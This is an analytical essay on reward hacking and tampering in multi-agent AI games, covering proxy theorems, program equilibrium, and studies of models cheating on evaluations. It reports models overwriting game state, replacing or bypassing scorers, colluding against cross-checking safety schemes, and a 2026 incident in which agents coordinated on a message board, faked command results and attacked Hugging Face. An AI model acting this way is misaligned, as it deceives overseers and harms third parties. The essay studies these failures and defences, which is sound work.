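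They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction, and some corner of the polytope is always among the best points.

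A proxy and a true reward are two directions with an angle between them. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true reward.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent has eight units of time and only two possible behaviours. Picking an apple takes one unit and cleaning once takes two, so the numbers of picks $x$ and cleanings $y$ must satisfy $x + 2y \leq 8$. The proxy counts only picks, while the true goal is $x + 3y$. The agent starts with two cleanings and no picks.

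| | Picks (proxy) | Cleanings | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| All idle time goes to picking | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| All time goes to picking | 8 | 0 | 8 |

While the agent has idle time, every extra pick is a gain. Once the idle time runs out, each extra pick takes time from cleaning, so the true goal falls while the proxy continues to rise. Karwowski and colleagues also use an example with two states and two actions to show that the outcome can change abruptly. As the angle between the proxy and true reward grows, the best policy for the proxy stays at the same corner until the angle passes a critical value, then jumps to another corner.

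The polytope depends on the rules of the environment, including which actions exist and what they do. Karwowski and colleagues hold those rules fixed, so what follows is an inference from their account. An agent that can write to the game's state has more actions than the designer listed, and the polytope gains new corners. If jumping directly onto apples halved the time per pick in the example, the agent could make 16 picks with no cleaning, far outside the old limit of $x + 2y \leq 8$.

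A designer could check the proxy against every policy the original rules allow and find no disagreement with the goal. But agents that change the rules can make new policies possible, which the check did not cover. Switching to one of these may raise the proxy while lowering performance on the goal.

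## Why the same freedom serves cooperation and exploitation

Gallego gave his programs access to the live game so that they could plan. Some of the honest programs used this access very well, but Agent 0 used it to create apples.

### What the programs did with the whole map

In Gathering, one honest program divides the orchard into a Voronoi partition, in which each cell belongs to the nearest agent by walking distance. At every step, it spreads outwards from all the agents in play, one cell at a time around the walls, and gives each cell to the agent that would reach it first, with ties going to the lower-numbered agent.

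Each agent then walks to the nearest ripe apple in its own territory. If there is none, it waits at the nearest bare patch it owns until an apple grows back, and it goes elsewhere only as a last resort. All ten copies of the program compute the same map from the same state, so they agree on who owns each apple without exchanging messages.

In Cleanup, the program that assigned more cleaners as the river got dirtier also chose where they should stand. It compared firing positions and directions, and sent each cleaner to a spot where one shot would remove a lot of waste. An agent loses a point for every shot, so cleaners lost fewer points for the same amount of waste removed. A program from a run with sparse feedback only turned the agent to the best of the four directions from its current position.

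An agent that saw only the cells around it could do little of this. Gallego concludes that the expressiveness behind such planning, the range of strategies the interface lets a program carry out, is "the same access that enables exploitation". In his software, an honest program plans its route by reading the list of ripe apples, and the apple-maker overwrites that same list. The prompt describes these parts of the state as readable, but the code checker cannot distinguish reading from writing, and nothing checks the state for changes after a program runs.

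### Hackable pairs

The claim would matter more if it held beyond one piece of software. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provide definitions that make it precise. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_G(\pi)$ its average return under the goal. The proxy and the goal are a *hackable pair* on a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

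$$J_M(\pi') > J_M(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_G(\pi') < J_G(\pi).$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

If a pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable on some set of policies, it is also hackable on every larger set, because the larger set contains the two policies that make the pair hackable. The reverse does not hold, so extra freedom can make a safe proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic.

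| Rooms cleaned | Value to the owner | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, or kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that the robot's battery lasts for only one room. The proxy then never reverses the owner's ranking of two options. It ranks the attic above the bedroom, which the owner values equally, but breaking a tie is not a reversal. With a bigger battery, the robot can clean both the bedroom and the kitchen. The owner prefers this to a clean attic, but the proxy does not rank it higher, so the proxy is now hackable even though it has not changed. A proxy that counted both the attic and the bedroom would remain unhackable with the bigger battery, because the kitchen is never worth more than the differences that this proxy measures.

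The same reasoning applies to an agent's interface. A program can ignore extra information about the state and leave extra actions unused, so more access adds policies without removing any. Skalse and colleagues hold the list of actions fixed, so in their framework a new action creates a new environment. But a program that never uses the new action earns exactly what it did before, so any earlier reversal remains.

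Some of the added policies may be excellent, like the one that divides the orchard by walking distance. The definition concerns only whether the proxy ranks policies correctly, and a designer may reasonably accept more possible ranking reversals for a much better harvest.

### When a pair is safe

Skalse and colleagues also proved that very few pairs of rewards are safe if policies can be random. Stationary policies choose each action with a probability that depends only on the present state. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies, either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility, but a proxy that is twice the goal is also safe.

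The argument is simplest for policies that can also flip a coin at the start of an episode and stick to the result. If a pair is unhackable, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. A weighted coin that chooses between these two can get any fraction of the way from worst to best, and the fraction is the same for both rewards. If another policy gets 30% of the way by the proxy and 60% by the goal, a coin that gets 45% of the way is better by the proxy and worse by the goal, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore get equally far by both rewards, which means that the proxy and the goal rank all policies alike.

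A stationary policy cannot remember the result of a coin flip, so Skalse and colleagues needed a different proof for stationary policies. Their proof relies on visit frequencies, which Karwowski and colleagues later used as the coordinates of their polytope. The theorem holds for any set that contains some policy and all small variations on it, so it still applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

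The robot with the small battery shows how little randomness is needed. If it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise stays on its charger, it averages 0.5 both on the proxy and in value to the owner. If it always cleans the bedroom, it scores 0 on the proxy, but its work is worth 1 to the owner.

Gallego's programs are deterministic, however, and a game with finitely many states has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the state alone. Skalse and colleagues proved that for finite sets of policies, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line.

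This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The proof builds a proxy by gradually altering the goal until two policies that ranked differently become tied. The resulting proxy loses that distinction but doesn't reverse any ranking. Building a proxy this way requires knowing the goal, and people use proxies mostly because they cannot compute the goal. The theorem also gives no reason to think efficiency is one of the safe proxies.

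### Metrics that the theorems do not cover

These theorems apply to rewards that add up step by step. Efficiency and peace have this form, but equality does not. Suppose two agents share 20 apples in each episode. Under one program, a coin flip at the start of the episode decides which agent gets them all. Under another, the agents take turns. Over many episodes, each agent averages 10 apples per episode under both programs, so if nothing else differs, any reward that adds up over steps has the same average under both. But equality is 0.5 in every episode of the first program and 1 in every episode of the second.

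Sustainability and the worst-off agent's return also fall outside the theorems, but the definition of a reversal still makes sense for them. In Gallego's follow-up study, for example, Gemini's programs tuned for efficiency scored slightly higher on efficiency than those tuned for the worst-off agent, but the worst-off agent did far better under the programs tuned for it. The gap in efficiency is small enough to be chance, but even a tie would mean that efficiency didn't reflect a large difference in how the worst-off agent fared.

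### How much the definition proves

A single reversal anywhere makes a pair hackable, even if no learning process would ever encounter it. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is arguably too strict, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward does not reflect it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the notion of an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". The test can be easier to pass on a much smaller set of policies. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the best policy for that proxy and a reference policy.

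Experiments have tested whether optimisation actually finds a reversal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built faulty proxies by hand for several environments. In some cases, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. By Skalse and colleagues' count, optimising the proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Karwowski and colleagues later found a much lower rate, about one in five, but both rates depend on which proxies the researchers chose.

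### When the designer is wrong about the rules

Skalse and colleagues' definition compares two rewards in one environment. In Gallego's test, the reward for picking an apple stayed the same, but the designer was wrong about what programs could do to the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this kind of mistake. Two sets of rules are *exploitable* if one policy does better than another under the first set but worse under the second.

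Applied to Cleanup, this would mean scoring every program twice, once by the printed rules, under which writing to the state has no effect, and once in the live game. Gemini's honest programs would score the same both times. The apple-maker's group beat them in the live game, but by the printed rules it would presumably score about as badly as ten simple harvesters and rank below the honest programs.

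*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are unavoidable on any set of policies that contains all small variations on some policy, unless the two sets of rules rank all policies alike or one of them makes all policies equally good. The proof does not require rewards to be linear in visit frequencies, but it concerns average returns, so it does not settle whether reversals are unavoidable when the metric is equality. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy do not guarantee a safe set of rules.

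The paper also derives how far ahead an agent can plan before the mistake may matter. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two sets of rules in the probabilities of what happens next, from 0 for identical rules to 1 for completely different outcomes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer tolerates reversals of size $\varepsilon$, the rules are safe for planning over at most

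$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

steps, where the number of steps is the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An edit that always changes the next state has $\delta = 1$, so $H = 1 + \varepsilon$. With a small tolerance, the guarantee covers little more than a single step.

### Reading and writing

The programs that divided the orchard read the agents' positions, the walls and the ripe apples, but never wrote to the state. They acted only by choosing permitted actions. All the edits required writing to the state. Gallego's "same access" therefore consists of two permissions, reading and writing, that software can separate, and he lists read-only access among the standard remedies. For these edits, the objection is right. The tension comes from how Gallego's software passes the game to the programs, and the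 coordination he observed did not require passing it that way.

The separation is harder when an agent's job requires changing what is being measured. A programmer's assistant has to change the code that the tests run on. A trading agent's orders move the prices that others use to judge how well the market works, and an agent that maintains a shared record has to be able to alter it. Robots planting trees in a real orchard would be creating apples legitimately, and a rule against changing the number of apples would forbid their work.

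Designers can sometimes separate what an agent may write from what it may not, as Gallego did for the coding agent in his follow-up study. This works when the agent's work and the measurement are in different places, but less well when the metric counts what the agent is supposed to change.

Agents can also do harm with read access alone. One Gathering program from a run with sparse feedback read how many hits each rival had taken. It fired whenever one more hit would knock out a rival straight ahead, turned to line up such a shot, and chased wounded rivals up to eight cells away. When its own agent was one hit from removal, it fled. To do this, the program needed the same positions that the peaceful program used to divide the orchard. In Cleanup, an agent can use a map of the waste to find where cleaning is most useful, but also to judge when it can safely leave the job to others.

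Read-only access would remove the policies that edit the game but leave those that attack or free-ride within the rules. The remaining policies are less dangerous to the social metrics in one respect, because they cannot produce more apples than the rules allow. They can still change who gets the apples, which the metrics only partly measure.

### Programs that read one another

Gallego's programs can read the state of the game but not each other's code. They hardly need to, since all ten are copies. But when different owners submit programs, reading each other's code can allow players to cooperate when they would otherwise betray each other.

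Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to player 1:

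| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without access to code, both players defect and get 1. Now suppose both players submit Tennenholtz's program, known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The codes match, so both players get 3. If player 2 submits anything else, CliqueBot defects, and player 2 gets 0 or 1. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which it never is in the ordinary game (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*).

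CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically to it if even one variable name differs. A later program, DupocBot, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability, implies that two DupocBots cooperate with each other when the permitted length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other's search for a proof.

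Another approach is to simulate the opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that usually simulate the other player but skip the simulation with a small probability $\varepsilon$, so that a chain of nested simulations eventually ends. With three players, each simulation starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new ones on average, so the number grows without bound if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. By the same arithmetic, ten players, as in Cleanup, would need an $\varepsilon$ above 8/9, and the programs would rarely simulate one another.

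### Threats in the same code

Program equilibrium can support unfair outcomes just as well as fair ones. For example, a modified CliqueBot could have player 2 always cooperate and player 1 defect with probability 0.6 when the two codes match, and still defect when they differ. If both players submit this program, player 1 averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2 and player 2 averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A player who switches to any other program triggers defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching and this is an equilibrium.

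The commitment that protected both players in the original version is now a threat that player 1 uses to take most of the gains. The general result, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), is that programs that read one another can sustain any feasible division of payoffs that is individually rational, meaning roughly that no player gets less than they could secure against hostile opponents.

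The exploitation would barely show in social metrics. The two players' combined payoff averages 5.4 out of a possible 6. Equality, computed from their average payoffs, is 0.72, higher than the 0.54 for Gemini's honest programs in Cleanup. The programs also never carry out the threat, so a metric that counts punishments, as the peace metric counts removals, would record none.

Cooperation between agents can also be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in safety schemes in which AI systems check one another's work. If each system is tempted to report the other but both gain from silence, their cooperation is collusion against the people who rely on the checks. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma experiments, giving programs more information about one another increased cooperation, which is the unwanted outcome in these safety schemes.

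Information about a program helps only if it reveals how the program will behave. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player observes, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. A program has this freedom if it can recognise tests, because it can then behave well on every test and defect elsewhere.

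### Tests with language models

For a long time this was mostly theory, because ordinary programs are bad at analyzing other programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced almost every name in the code with a meaningless string. But it is easier to predict how a program will treat a harmless opponent than a rival that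 is reading its code.

In a further experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten rounds of such games and saw their opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they often wrote code that seemed intended mainly to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents had moderate losses against both other types, and they often wrote defences against the programs they had read.

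Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, where players on a grid can take coins that are worth more to someone else, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. These results come from one model and ten runs per pairing, but they don't support the idea that readable code favours cooperation in general.

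Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English. In each round, one player decides whether to share a sum of money or keep it all, and a language model works out the decision by reading both players' strategies. Of the nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it. The two that ignored their opponents did worst; the one that always shared came eighth and the one that never shared came last.

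The runner-up used a harsher rule than the winner and scored almost as well. It shared only with strategies that it classified as cooperative but not too generous, and it took everything from the rest, including four that shared with it. Glass intended this rule to discourage support for exploiters, so it both enforces cooperation and lets the strategy profit from cooperators. The ranking depends on which strategies took part, and Glass chose all nine.

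### Skills that serve both purposes

Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems use the term *differential capabilities* when discussing skills that can serve both social and antisocial ends. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) take the term from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda by Dafoe and colleagues, and test whether better strategy-writing helps aggressive or cooperative players more.

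Researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, then had it turn them into code. In another version, the model criticised and rewrote each strategy before coding it. The table gives the average payoff per round to the strategy named first.

| Strategy and opponent | First draft | After self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
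| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 2.53 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 |

Willis and colleagues warn that self-criticism could be dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more viable. Against cooperative opponents, aggressive strategies scored 0.91 points per round less than cooperative ones before self-criticism, and only 0.42 less after it. But the aggressive strategies improved by cooperating more. Before self-criticism, a player facing an aggressive opponent did better by being aggressive too, so aggression could sustain itself. After self-criticism, cooperative strategies did better than aggressive ones against every type of opponent.

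## Whether agents tamper without being asked

Claude Opus 4.6 edited the game because Gallego asked it to look for exploits, so his test does not show whether a model would tamper when told only to get a high score, or whether groups of agents would tamper together. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from tests of coding and hacking ability in 2025 and 2026. Neither behavior has been observed so far in Gallego's own games.

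### No exploits in the ordinary runs

Gallego writes that he found no evidence of reward hacking in his main experiments, and he leaves open whether exploits would appear without an adversarial prompt. He doesn't describe how he looked for them, but the scores give his finding some independent support. No run in Gathering exceeded the limit set by the regrowth timer, and the best run in Cleanup reached only about a third of the efficiency that ten agents making apples could approach. These scores would probably have revealed large-scale apple-making, but they would not reveal smaller edits, such as occasionally removing a little waste.

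The sample is also small, with only 24 runs (two games, two models, two kinds of feedback and three repeats). Even if Gallego checked every program, models that tamper in 12% of runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of not tampering in any of the 24.

The prompt gave the models little encouragement to tamper. They were told to use only the ready-made functions and the parts of the state listed as readable, though they were not explicitly forbidden to write to the state. The prompt described the rules of the game but did not include its source code, whereas Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the environment before it wrote its exploits.

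The coding agent in the follow-up study had more opportunity to tamper. It could read the game's source code, and because it was also Claude Opus 4.6, it could presumably have found similar exploits. Over 12 runs it tried about 90 changes to the synthesis loop. Gallego inspected the final version from each run for functions that hard-coded actions, interfered with the game's random numbers or revealed hidden information, and for settings that suited particular random seeds. He found none. When the coding agent was targeting the worst-off agent's return, it tended to raise the number of test seeds, from 5 to 8 and then 12, which makes a lucky score less likely. The closest thing to gaming was a worked example so detailed that the policy-writing model more or less copied it. The copied program did badly on the held-out seeds, so the score fell.

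The coding agent could not change the simulator, the scoring or the code checker, so the fact that it left them alone is not evidence of what it would have done with access.

The inspection is more informative about the parts that the coding agent could change. The agent wrote functions for the programs to call during play, and the published examples take the game as an input. Such a function could have created apples, unless the software passed it a protected copy of the game, which Gallego doesn't mention. None of the functions in the final versions created apples. But he doesn't report inspecting the 46 changes that the agent tried and discarded, which would include any exploit that failed to raise the score.

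### Coding models that cheat on tests

Language models have often cheated on coding tests without anyone asking them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's o3 model and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it tried to cheat in about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

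Access to the scorer may explain the difference. In RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But METR notes that RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that the software around the model was different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access.

Some of these exploits interfered with the scoring itself, whereas the ones in Cleanup changed only the state of the game. In a task that called for a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time it. In another run, o3 changed how the software tested whether two values were equal, so that any answer would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

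METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. The table shows the share of runs in which o3's first response included a plan to cheat, as listed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
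| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use the work to combat Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

A single run changes the rate by five percentage points here, so chance could easily account for the differences. METR concluded that telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the wording of Gallego's prompt was enough to prevent tampering, although his experiments used different models and a very different task.

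Misunderstanding the user's intention does not explain all of the cheating. After o3 produced the plan to return the scorer's own answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

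METR's rates may be too low, because some cheating is hard to find. METR looked for it by examining unusually high scores and by having another model review the transcripts. On runs by an older model, the two methods together found five cases, but only two of these turned up under both. METR then read every run in the groups of tasks where high scores had revealed cheating. It found many more examples, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced unusually high scores. Gallego's inspection of final versions could also miss failed attempts.

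### A metric that depends on how cheating counts

By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's metrics, the *time horizon*, unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test with more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

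METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task does not allow, instead of solving the task as intended. By this definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with such runs:

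| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting these runs as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative.

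As with efficiency in Cleanup, an accurate count of passes does not show whether the model did the intended work. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Why the rates differ so much

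Gallego found no gaming in the loops that Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned. But METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software.

One possible explanation is that models cheat more when honest work fails. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. He also describes agents that looked for workarounds after the Qwen Team, the AI developers who trained them, blocked some of the commands the agents had used to cheat. In Gallego's experiments, honest revisions raised the scores substantially, so the models may have had little need for an exploit. Gallego did not test this by making it harder or impossible to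 play the games well within the rules.

Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero describes a comparison by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Results on the ImpossibleBench benchmark were similar, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. The results may differ partly because the tests measure different things.

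Many published rates also count behavior other than tampering. Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer instead of working one out. Retrieving answers makes the score a poor measure of ability, but it doesn't change the problem or the scoring code. A high rate of it is therefore weak evidence that a model would rewrite a game's state.

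A model's training may affect how it behaves when someone later asks it for a high score. According to Rogero's summary of a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that learned to exploit its rewards during training became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. If so, good behaviour in conversation would be a poor predictor of what a model does when it writes programs for a score.

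Rogero reports that researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then tested what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. The model's weights never change in Gallego's synthesis loop, so any such tendency would have to come from earlier training. A differently trained model could therefore behave differently in the same loop with the same prompts.

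### When groups of agents exploit an environment

Multi-agent exploits predate language-model agents. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned reward when they could see at least one hider. The agents found several faults in the simulator without being told to look for them. Seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over walls, and hiders exploited how the simulator handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the playing area.

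The reward in hide-and-seek depended on the whole team, so it resembles a social metric more than a coding score does. But the agents could act only through the game's controls. They exploited faults in the simulator's physics and, unlike agent 0 in Cleanup, could not write to its state directly. They also learned by playing a very large number of games, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 could read a description of an environment and write an exploit.

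### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents tried to defeat the scoring of a test. OpenAI was evaluating tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Under the instructions, any other approach counted as a failure. The benchmark's creators estimate that they unintentionally made 30–40% of the tasks impossible to complete through the specified weakness.

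OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how some of them, mostly those with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the messages that shared information were about ways to cheat.

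Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required proof without completing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject proof obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no check on how the proof was obtained, so simply submitting it would have worked.

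This search led about 700 of them to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive was to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, also lists learning how to deceive the scorer as the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents had other motives, such as finding a solution to their own task or obtaining passwords and shared computing resources.

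Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this, but "unprompted" describes the first agents better than later ones. Agents that reached the board received requests and assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain why they complied. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting the same internal system for more than two months during training. After a crash in early July, OpenAI removed the access the models had gained and fixed the faults, but it continued training the models.

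The number of participants gives a poor estimate of how often agents tamper. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. But agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used it. The 700 agents involved also didn't decide independently, since they could all read the same messages and about 95% were copies of one internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

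The evidence also has unusual weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited the scope of their investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 96 of the records, agents had faked the results of commands. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

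### How the incident differs from inflating a social metric

ExploitGym has no social metric. It scores each agent on its own task, and one agent's pass doesn't raise another's score. In Cleanup, by contrast, each apple that agent 0 created could immediately add to the group's total. The attack on Hugging Face did not directly raise any score, because the agents were looking for information they could use later to deceive the scorer.

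The agents in July also had to break through restrictions to get the access they wanted, whereas Gallego's software gave every program access to the live game from the start. One program was enough to inflate the group's metrics in Cleanup, but the agents on the message board pooled discoveries and shared tools. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have made the same progress alone.

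Some agents were willing to fail their own tasks to help the rest. They risked breaking the program they were supposed to attack, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn how the testing system responded. An agent in Cleanup makes a similar trade when it gives up a point to clean the river for everyone. The sacrifice in July was often smaller than it looks, because recruiters often chose volunteers with little computing budget left, and sometimes pointed out that a volunteer had already ruined its own chance of passing.

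A metric that counted only how much the agents helped one another would probably have given this group a high score. It would have measured their cooperation correctly, but much of that cooperation was meant to defeat the test.

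## How a metric can be protected and what protection costs

A social metric needs protection from tampering, in which an agent alters the state used to compute the metric, and from gaming, in which an agent raises the metric through permitted actions that do not serve the goal. Few defences work against both. Most defences also remove something the designer wanted, such as information that helps agents coordinate.

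### Limiting what agents can change

All five exploits in Cleanup worked because a program could write to the live game. Gallego names read-only access, process isolation and state hashing as standard remedies, but he did not test them.

The simplest form of read-only access is to give each program a copy of the state. Any changes the program makes affect only the copy, which the software discards once the program has returned its action. Each agent needs its own copy. If all ten shared one, agent 0's program could mark every apple in it as gone before the other programs read it. The actual game state would not change, but the example program in Gallego's prompt stands still when it finds no apple. If the other nine agents ran that program, they would stop harvesting, and agent 0 could harvest alone.

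Marking the original state as read-only is quicker but gives weaker protection. The game stores its state in arrays from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and code that can access an array can often turn its read-only setting off. Process isolation prevents this by running each program separately from the game. The program receives the state as data and sends back a single number for its action, so it can't alter the game's own arrays.

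With state hashing, the software computes a short fingerprint of the state before and after it calls a program. If the fingerprints differ, the program has changed the state, and the software can restore the old state and disqualify the program. A fingerprint shows who tampered, which a copy does not, but it covers only the parts of the state that the designer includes. In Gathering, a fingerprint that left out the regrowth timers would not change if a program set them all to zero.

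Separate copies, separate processes and complete fingerprints would each stop all five edits, because every edit writes to the agents' positions, their time-outs, the waste or the list of ripe apples. They would add little computing time. In Gallego's follow-up study, calls to the language model took up 86–97% of the time needed to write and test programs, so even if isolation doubled the remaining time, the process would take at most 14% longer. Protection has a much greater drawback for agents whose job is to change the thing being measured, since they cannot work without write access.

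These restrictions do nothing against gaming, such as shooting rivals in Gathering to get their share of the apples.

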